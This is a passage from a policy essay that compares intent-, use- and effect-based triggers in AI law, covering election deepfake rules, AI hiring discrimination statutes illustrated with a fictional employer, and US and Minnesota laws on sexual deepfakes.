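Very few of these cases lead to punishment. By 20 May 2026 the commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts and issued 32 warnings, but had made only two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) dates the first reported fines to December 2025, two years after the law passed, when two people had to pay 5 million won (about $3,400) each. The first complaint to the police, in February 2026, concerned a would-be mayoral candidate in Ulsan who had posted a fake news report saying *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead his district.

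Korea JoongAng Daily describes the cases that led to formal action as intentional or malicious. Using AI therefore seems to be enough to have a post removed, while punishment usually seems to depend on what the person intended. People who post harmless material have to rely on officials' restraint. The commission says supporters often ask why it interferes with posts they made "out of fan support".

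In May 2026, for example, thousands of people saw an image that appeared to show a candidate, Cho Kuk, from behind, carrying his shopping through a market in a party jacket. It later emerged that AI had made the image, and his campaign denied any involvement. The image is fake and realistic, but it is hard to say what harm it did. The published totals don't separate images like this one from fabricated scandals, so we can't use them to work out how much of what the commission removes is dangerous.

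Removal also has limits. Officials can't easily see what people share in private group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. On public sites, about 251,000 illegal election posts of all kinds were detected across four elections, and 11,105 of them, only about 4 percent, were still online despite deletion requests (Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*). Foreign platforms such as Facebook and YouTube were particularly slow to act, and removing a post after the vote is too late to stop it from influencing voters.

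### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act uses different triggers for companies that provide AI systems and for the people or organisations that use them. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that other software can read. This is close to a bare use trigger, because the duty applies whatever the output shows, even if it is a stock image of a family at breakfast. The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in, such as spell-checkers and ordinary colour correction.

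The duty to tell viewers is narrower. It falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system, and for images, audio and video it applies only to deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty applies whether or not the deployer intended to deceive anyone. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

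Satire gets a lighter duty. If a work is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional, the deployer need only disclose that it contains AI-made content, in a way that doesn't hamper enjoyment of the work. A line in the caption might be enough, whereas under California's format rules the label could have filled the screen. Deadpan satirists still face a risk, because their work may not count as "evidently" satirical.

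The Act also excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. The volunteer who cloned a rival candidate's voice might therefore not have to label the clip, depending on whether unpaid campaigning counts as personal. A party that hired someone to make the same clip would have to label it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), the American states of Colorado and Washington also require labels in a file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, as well as visible or audible ones. Colorado's metadata must identify the tool and when someone used it. These marks would help with detection only if platforms preserve them when people upload files.

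### Do campaigns label their AI content?

The largest study of the question is by Gueorguieva and colleagues. They listed 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025 and collected all the campaign websites, emails and posts on X that they could find. This gave them about 30,000 samples of text and 104,562 images. They did not analyse video.

They checked the text with Pangram, a commercial detector that performs well in independent tests but is less reliable on short posts. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, whether AI had made each image. The tools flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images.

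Two of the researchers checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images for disclosures and found none from either the candidate or the platform. A search of the campaign websites for AI-related wording found only one disclosure, a notice that the site contained AI-made content, with no indication of which content was AI-made.

The image result is less certain than it looks. The researchers tested the image detector on 340 pictures from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI-made. It agreed with the labels 78.3 percent of the time, missed AI images in 16.5 percent of cases and wrongly flagged real ones in 5.2 percent. These percentages are shares of all 340 pictures, so the detector wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real ones, a false alarm rate of roughly 10 percent. It flagged only 6.1 percent of the campaigns' images, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on those,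 but nobody knows how much lower, and many of the 505 posts may have contained ordinary photographs that needed no label. Even if only a fifth of the images were AI-made, about a hundred posts by candidates contained AI images, and none had a label.

A missing label also does not necessarily break the law. Most of the state laws cover only deceptive content, and many apply only for a few months before an election. The researchers did not try to judge which items were deceptive, so their study measures how rarely campaigns disclose AI, not how often they break the law. Some candidates may not know they are using AI, because contractors build their websites. They would still be responsible under a use trigger with no mental element.

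The study also tested whether state laws are associated with less AI use. The researchers compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for changes that affected every state. They scored each candidate from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content).

| Candidates | Difference in score under a state law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
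| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal interval excludes zero. A reduction of 0.035 is small on a scale of 0 to 1 but large compared with the average US House candidate's AI use, which scored 0.062 in 2024. The laws may not have caused it. Only 14 states changed their rules during the period, and the researchers tested several groups and outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. They present the differences as descriptive, not as evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Disclosure laws require campaigns to label AI content, not to make less of it, so even full compliance might not change these scores.

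Paid adverts show a similar pattern. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced adverts by early September 2026. According to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), 69 percent of these adverts, accounting for 78 percent of the spending, had no AI disclaimer. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) puts the total by 11 October at 220 videos and more than $137 million, with more than 70 percent of the videos unlabelled.

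The true unlabelled share is probably higher, because the group found some adverts by searching for AI disclaimers, which finds only labelled adverts. But many of the unlabelled adverts were lawful. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that AI adverts ran in Kansas's US Senate race and in a Missouri House race, and that neither state requires disclosure. A trigger based only on the use of AI also treats all adverts that use it alike, although they use it for very different things. Some use AI to replace stock footage of a handshake. One from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue he never gave.

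### What a label does to viewers

Campaigns have a good reason to leave AI labels off. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign materials rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. Labeling rules therefore put honest campaigns at a disadvantage unless the authorities are likely to catch dishonest ones.

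Labels also reduce belief in true content. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines, some of them labeled as AI-generated. The label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. People seemed to assume that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely, without human supervision.

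A label becomes less useful as a sign of deception as the law's wording covers more harmless content. If a law requires the same label for an AI-translated speech and an invented confession, viewers will trust the translation a little less than they should, and the label will barely warn them about the confession.

A labeling rule could make unlabeled fakes more credible if only some campaigns obey it. In a 2020 study of fact-checkers' warnings, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people judged false headlines without a warning to be more accurate when other false headlines had one. Those warnings were about truth, not AI, so the result may not carry over to AI labels.

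### How much would a bare use trigger catch?

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how common AI-made images were on social media around Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025. The researchers ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts made on X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. It flagged 5.9 percent of them, or about 11,000. The researchers call all of these deepfakes, but they use the word for any AI-made image, not only realistic fakes of people.

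An AI model then sorted the flagged posts by their apparent message. The researchers write that most were either benign, such as memes and illustrations, or not political, but the two groups together make up 49.4 percent. If Canada had required a label on every AI image in posts about the election, the rule would have covered about 5,400 posts in six days.

The other half isn't all deceptive either. It includes "defamatory" images, which in this study means ones that mock or attack somebody, and "propaganda", which promotes a leader or party. A crude AI cartoon of a party leader would count as defamatory, but it wouldn't deceive anyone. Only the "fabricated" category imitates news or other realistic scenes. These images were less common but drew more views than most other political categories. A rule that covered only realistic AI content, as South Korea's ban and the EU's visible label do,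 would exclude many of the harmless posts but still cover the category that worries the researchers most.

The harmful posts also had a small audience. Politically harmful AI images received 0.1 percent of all views on X in the sample, and AI images as a whole received 0.5 percent. The study covers less than a week of one election and does not include video or private messages, so a single convincing fake could still matter more than these figures suggest.

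A broad use trigger would affect some parties more than others. In Canada, the detector flagged 9.2 percent of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9 percent from left-leaning ones. In the United States, Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81 percent of the AI adverts that the Wesleyan group had counted by October 2026. Even-handed enforcement would therefore fall mostly on one side, which would probably accuse the enforcers of bias.

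Enforcers would also accuse some people wrongly. In a test on images from the same platforms, the Canadian detector correctly classified 99.2 percent of the real images and 77.9 percent of the fake ones. These are good results, but real images vastly outnumber fake ones, so even a low error rate produces many false flags. If the same error rates held for the whole sample, about 12,300 of the 187,778 images came from AI, and the detector would have caught about 9,600 of them. It would also have wrongly flagged about 1,400 of the 175,500 real images. An authority that fined people based only on the detector's results would be wrong about one time in eight.

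## Discrimination by AI: intent, use and effect compared

When an AI tool treats one group worse than another, often nobody involved knows, and legislators disagree about whether that should matter. Texas requires proof that somebody intended to discriminate. New York City and Colorado regulate the use of the tool, while Illinois law, like older federal law, depends on the tool's effect on different groups. All these laws cover hiring, so we can compare them by applying each one to the same employer.

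### One employer and a ratio of 0.6

Marlow, a fictional freight company, is hiring warehouse supervisors. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and a tool from an outside vendor scores their CVs. The tool rejects everyone below a set score, which leaves 500 men and 300 women for a recruiter to interview.

The vendor built the tool from records of which past employees had stayed longest, and the model learned to mark down people with gaps in their work history. More of the women than the men have such gaps, often because they took time off to raise children. Nobody at Marlow or the vendor wanted the tool to disadvantage women, but nobody had checked whether it did.

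Auditors usually measure such a gap with an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Marlow's is 30 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.6. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, enforcers generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to pass 400 women.

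The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not prove that anyone broke the law. It also ignores the number of applicants. If ten men and ten women applied and the tool passed five men and three women, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily have produced it. With a thousand of each at the same pass rates, chance would be an implausible explanation. The 1978 guidelines therefore direct enforcers to consider statistical significance too.

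| Law | Trigger | Marlow's position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Intent to discriminate | No breach |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Use of a tool that substantially assists or replaces human discretion | Must publish the ratio and notify applicants, but can keep the tool |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Use of a tool that materially influences a decision | Must notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human review, but can keep the tool |
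| Illinois HB 3773 | Discriminatory effect | Probably a breach, unless Marlow can justify the tool |
| Federal disparate impact doctrine | Discriminatory effect | A breach, unless Marlow can justify the tool |

### Texas: a gap that nobody intended

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a gap between groups that results from a neutral practice, is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent, so Marlow has not broken the law.

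The words "by itself" mean that the ratio can still have some use as evidence. If a manager at Marlow had written a message saying that women never last in the job and then chosen this tool, the state could use the ratio along with that message as evidence of intent.

Suppose instead that Marlow calculates the ratio, sees 0.6 and keeps the tool because it saves money. Marlow now knows the tool's effect on women, but the Model Penal Code ranks knowledge below purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 case about a hiring preference for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the Texas act the same way, Marlow could keep the tool indefinitely without breaching the act.

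The ban also adds little to existing law. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* that Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination. The act does add a separate enforcement system, but it is weak.

Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, so rejected applicants cannot sue under it. The attorney general must first give the company written notice and 60 days to cure the violation. A company that cures it, documents the cure and changes its policies avoids a lawsuit, although it is unclear how a company could cure an intent to discriminate except by withdrawing the tool. If the violation is not cured, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

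The act's defences are poorly suited to an intent trigger. A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk management framework. These defences make sense for accidental bias, which the act does not prohibit. A company is unlikely to discover its own intent by testing its software, though it might discover an employee's.

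Violations are even harder to detect. Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that private employers do not have to tell applicants about their use of AI, so a woman whom Marlow's tool rejects may never learn that it exists. The act lets the attorney general demand documents after receiving a complaint through an online portal. In late May 2026 the portal was not yet live, and it was due by 1 September. Read literally, the act may not even let her use the portal, because it provides the portal for a "consumer" and defines that word to exclude anyone acting in an employment context.

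As far as public reports show, the attorney general has not yet brought a discrimination case under the act. That could mean that Texas companies do not discriminate on purpose, or that nobody is able to complain when they do.

### New York City: employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, has a use trigger. An employer can use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, calculating impact ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. Marlow would have to publish its ratio of 0.6 but could then keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

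The law covers a tool only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reads this phrase narrowly. A tool meets the test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, such as a recruiter's opinion.

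Marlow is covered because its tool rejects people before anyone reads their CVs. If the recruiter instead read every CV and treated the score as one factor, no more important than experience, Marlow would have no obligations under the law, even if the recruiter agreed with the score every time. Marlow decides for itself whether it is covered and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues describe how this discretion affects enforcement. Their 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

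Those figures are below 5 percent, but the researchers do not say that the other employers broke the law. An employer that has published nothing might not use a hiring tool. It might use one but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not apply because its recruiters have enough say. Or it might know that the law applies and be ignoring it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and the researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance".

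Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain the result. Marlow has good reason to stay silent. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 would give rejected women evidence for a lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and every day of use counts separately, so a year of silence could in theory cost more than half a million dollars. How much this deters Marlow depends on how likely the city is to notice.

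The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

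The 17 cases are only potential breaches, since the auditors were also unsure who is covered. Even so, the difference between one and 17 is too large for the wording alone to explain, and the department did not look very hard for breaches.

The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement, even if it believes it is exempt. Failing to file would then itself be a breach, and officials could check the reasons employers gave for claiming an exemption.

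### Colorado: how much influence is enough?

Colorado first tried to regulate effects. Its 2024 AI act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Less than three weeks later, the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the act before it ever applied. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

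As of early December 2026, Colorado's new law is not yet in force. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

The law applies when the output of an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or insurance. The output must be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Marlow's tool clearly qualifies. Marlow would have to tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool, which it could do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant could then correct factual errors in her data and ask for a human review, "to the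 extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the tool's answer.

These rights would help a woman whose CV the tool had misread, but they would help much less with the gap in her work history, which is accurately recorded. A reviewer who also thinks gaps are a bad sign will reject her again.

A single phrase can determine whether a use trigger covers a tool. In one version of the Marlow example, a recruiter reads every CV alongside the tool's score. New York City's law would cover Marlow only if the score counted for more than any other factor or could overrule the recruiter. Colorado's would probably cover it if the score changed who got interviews. California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's and, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, cover a tool only if it makes the decision without human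 involvement. They would not cover Marlow if the recruiter understood the score, considered it with the other information and had authority to decide differently.

Technology companies prefer California's approach. CCIA (2026), a trade association, argued that Colorado's test is much broader and could disrupt routine hiring. Colorado's attorney general responded to the uncertainty by drafting presumptions about when a tool has material influence. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes two proposed versions, which differ mainly in how much independent human judgement a company must show to rebut the presumption. Companies could satisfy the less demanding version with many of the procedures they already use. Both versions give employers an incentive to document that recruiters exercise independent judgement rather than ensure that they do, because documenting it is much easier.

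The attorney general has also suggested that intent will matter in practice. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes an official letter promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. He objects that the promise is not binding and that the letter does not define those words. South Korea's election commission similarly applies a use trigger broadly but punishes only deliberate cases. Colorado's statute itself lets the attorney general skip the usual 60-day cure period if a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

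A lack of money may limit enforcement more than the law's wording does. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but only the attorney general can seek them. For the law's first fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

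### When a job advert counts as a decision

Texas considered a much broader law before it settled on an intent-based one. House Bill 1709 would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. Its definition of a "decision" covered the many small choices that lead up to hiring someone, as well as the choice of whom to hire, so it could have applied to a job advert on social media. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could also have covered an employer who used a language model to help write the job description.

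Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of the advert doesn't quite work because it features a small business and, by their own account, the bill exempted users of AI that the federal Small Business Administration classed as small. But a large employer would have faced the problem. They argue that the paperwork would have put some companies off AI altogether, and that in others, senior managers would have taken control of how staff could use it, which tends to slow down experiments.

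The wide definition was more reasonable than the example suggests, because the algorithm that places an advert can discriminate. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook and chose the same target audience for all of them. Facebook's system showed adverts for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was 85 percent women, and adverts for lumber jobs to one that was 90 percent men. An audit of the CV tool would not count women who could not apply because they never saw Marlow's advert.

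Colorado's new law takes the opposite approach and excludes all advertising, along with tools that only summarise or draft text for a person to review. These exclusions exempt many harmless uses, but the law also would not apply to the system that placed Marlow's adverts, even if they reached mostly men.

A better rule might cover advert delivery but require less of the advertiser. Unlike Marlow, the platform knows who saw the advert, so requiring the platform to measure the gap would make more sense than making thousands of employers write assessments of a system they cannot inspect.

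### Effect: Illinois and the older federal doctrine

American law has prohibited some unintended discrimination for more than fifty years. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that such requirements could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

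Congress wrote this disparate impact doctrine into the statute in 1991. A claim has up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. A ratio of 0.6 among 2,000 applicants would be strong evidence against Marlow's tool.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Marlow would need evidence that gaps in a work history predict how well supervisors perform, or at least how long they stay and why that matters.
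3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact that meets the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The third step suits AI unusually well, because a vendor can retrain a model and compare the results. Suppose the tool, retrained without the data on gaps, predicts performance almost as well and passes 48 percent of men and 42 percent of women. The ratio rises to 0.875, and Marlow would find it hard to explain why it kept the old version.

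Illinois applied the same idea to AI in House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", and also bars them from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The law covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers must notify people when they use AI for these purposes, so the law combines an outcome trigger with a use trigger.

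The Illinois law sets no ratio at which an effect becomes discriminatory, and the new provision does not mention business necessity. Illinois courts often follow federal cases, so they may well allow a business necessity defence, but Marlow could not be certain. Applicants can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and may later be able to sue, so the law has many more potential enforcers than the Texas or Colorado acts.

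The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, moved to close its remaining disparate impact cases. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, which an executive order cannot repeal, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the lawsuit themselves.

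The administration also objects to state laws. In a second order, in December 2025, it complained that Colorado's original act might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal of July 2026 also named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

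### Should an unintended gap be enough?

The main argument for an effect test is that a model can discriminate even when no one intended it to. Marlow's managers wanted good supervisors, and the vendor's engineers wanted accurate predictions. Investigators could read every email at both companies without learning why the tool rejected 700 women, but anyone with the list of applicants could calculate the ratio in minutes.

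A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows how much the choice of trigger can matter. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and been rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, but it let Mobley keep pursuing that question, which an intent trigger alone would have prevented.

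An effect test also catches people who discriminate on purpose but hide their intent. A company that wanted fewer women could try several tools, pick the one with the lowest ratio and never write down why. The state probably could not prove its case under the Texas act.

Critics reply that effect tests push employers to adjust outcomes. The quickest way for Marlow to reach 0.8 would be to lower the pass mark for women until 100 more of them passed. But the 1991 law that codified disparate impact also bans different cutoff scores for different sexes or races. The law also limits when an employer can discard test results. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using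 the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

An employer can therefore face a claim for keeping a test and another for dropping it. The safest course is to check a tool before using it on real applicants, when nobody would lose out if it were changed. Marlow could run that check on the vendor's test data. Changing the tool would be much harder for an employer that discovered the gap halfway through hiring.

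A tool can also meet a fixed ratio for pass rates even as the ratio between its rejection rates gets worse. Suppose Marlow lowers the pass mark for everyone, so that the tool passes 90 percent of men and 78 percent of women. The ratio of pass rates rises to 0.87, above the four-fifths threshold. But the tool now rejects 22 percent of women and 10 percent of men, so women are rejected at more than twice the rate of men, up from 1.4 times before. Because Marlow has no more jobs to fill, the recruiter will now make most of the cuts in interviews, where bias is harder to measure. Courts that consider statistical significance and the whole hiring process are less easily misled than courts applying a law that relies on one number.

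Some employers might abandon AI tools and go back to reading CVs by hand. This could make matters worse, because a recruiter who dislikes gaps in a work history may reject as many women as the tool did without leaving any scores to audit. An effect test that applies only to AI, like the Illinois provision, gives employers more reason to switch than a test that covers every hiring method. Marlow would still face the general federal doctrine if it switched.

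The other objection is that an effect test punishes people who did nothing wrong. This has some force against a rule with no defences, but under the federal doctrine an employer with a good reason for its practice can win. If the employer loses a disparate impact case, a court can order remedies such as back pay or a change in the practice, but Congress allowed compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. It seems sensible to require intent for punishment and only an effect for correction.

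Blame can also fall on the wrong company. Marlow did not choose the training data, and the vendor may have refused to let it inspect the model. Colorado's new law addresses this in the part that preserves claims under older discrimination statutes. Courts must divide fault between the vendor and the employer, and a vendor cannot use its contract to make customers pay for discrimination it caused. The vendor is liable only if the customer used the tool as the vendor intended or advertised, which Marlow did.

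## Sexual deepfakes: intent, harm and rules on tools

A legislature can require both intent and effect, or accept either. The United States adopted the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025 against people who publish sexual images without consent. When the image is a deepfake of an adult, the Act accepts either intent or effect. In 2026, Minnesota instead regulated the companies that offer deepfake tools, whatever their users intend.

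### Joining triggers with "and" or "or"

A law that requires proof of both intent to harm and actual harm covers fewer people than one that requires proof of either. Suppose prosecutors could prove intent in 50 percent of cases and harm in 80 percent. If the two were independent, prosecutors could prove both in 40 percent of cases and at least one in 90 percent. In practice, the two tend to occur together, because people who want to hurt someone usually publish the image where it will do harm. But even if every case with provable intent also had provable harm, prosecutors could prove both in only 50 percent of cases and at least one in 80 percent.

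Under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), publishing a deepfake of an adult is an offense only if publication "is intended to cause harm" or "causes harm, including psychological, financial, or reputational harm". The table applies intent-based and outcome-based rules to four people who each publish a realistic fake nude of the same woman without her consent.

| Who publishes it | Intends harm | Causes harm | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
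|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former partner who wants to humiliate her, and she finds it | Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| A former partner who wants to humiliate her, but the site deletes it before anyone looks | Yes | No | Not covered | Covered |
| A man who only wants clicks, and her employer sees it | No | Yes | Not covered | Covered |
| A stranger in a private group where nobody knows her, and she never finds out | No | No | Not covered | Not covered |

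The best argument for a harm-based trigger is the case of a man who shares a sexual deepfake of a woman to get clicks. Even if a jury believes that he bore her no ill will, he is guilty if the image harmed her. Harm is also easier to prove than intent, because she can testify about the work she missed or the job she lost. But she has to do so in open court, where the defence may argue that somebody else's copy of the image caused the harm.

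### The rest of the federal offence

Prosecutors must prove all of the Act's other elements, which keeps the offence fairly narrow. The defendant must have knowingly published the deepfake online, and the person in it must be identifiable and not have consented. The image must not show something that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

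The Act calls such a deepfake a "digital forgery". The definition, reprinted in Grand River Solutions' *Definitions* (2025), covers images made with AI or any other "technological means", so prosecutors don't have to prove that AI made the image. The image must also be indistinguishable, to a reasonable person, from an authentic one. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) explains that for real photographs, the prosecution must instead show that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was created or obtained. The prosecution need only show that the publisher should have known this, which is a negligence standard.

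Under the rule for minors, the publisher must intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire, according to the National Law Review. Proof of harm cannot replace that intent. The sexual purpose would probably cover the stranger in the private group if the person in the image were a child. Consent and public concern are irrelevant, and the maximum sentence is three years.

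Platforms have a separate duty to run what Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) calls a "report and removal process", and must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They do not have to find out what the poster intended or whether anyone suffered harm, so removal is much faster than a prosecution. Skipping those questions also makes the process easier to misuse. A platform has two days to judge a complaint and could face the Federal Trade Commission if it wrongly refuses, so it has an incentive to delete lawful images as well.

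Victims may have no federal claim for damages over a deepfake. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that the Act doesn't expressly let them sue and that it is unsettled whether a 2022 law allowing lawsuits over real images also covers synthetic ones.

### Minnesota's ban on the tool

The federal offence applies only when someone publishes an image or threatens to. Minnesota's law applies earlier, when a tool makes the image. Three women testified for the bill in February 2026 after a trusted friend had turned their photographs into pornography. One of them told legislators that he had done this to more than 80 others. The bill passed with one vote against it across both chambers, and the governor signed it on 7 May.

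The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting a user access, download or use it to "nudify" an image or video. They also must not nudify one on a user's behalf. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The definition covers only results so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. The law also bans advertising such services.

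Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The federal Act does not provide a private claim.

This is a use trigger, but it applies to the provider. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool makes and edits pictures, complained in its lawsuit that liability depends only on whether a user "succeeded in creating a covered image" (The Center Square). However, the law penalises an unlawful "download" separately from a "use", so the state could argue that a company breaks it by supplying a nudification app, even if no one has made a picture with it yet.

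xAI's lawyers calculated that 100,000 prohibited images could cost a company $50 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law*. That is the maximum, and a court could order much less. But suppose users in Minnesota make 100,000 attempts to undress people and a company's filter blocks 99.9 percent of them. The remaining 100 images still expose the company to penalties of up to $50 million. A negligence rule might excuse a company with such a good filter, whereas this law gives it a reason to block many innocent requests too.

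Minnesota argues for regulating the tool because users are often hard to prosecute. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office points out that criminal law needs an identifiable defendant within the state's jurisdiction, and that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. Removal laws work only once someone has seen the image. The provider is easier to find, and xAI admits that it can switch the feature off selectively.

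xAI's own enforcement figures support the state on this point. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reports that the company says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. Several reports may concern the same person, and arrests take time, but prosecuting users one by one clearly leaves most of the problem untouched.

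### Lawful images that the ban covers

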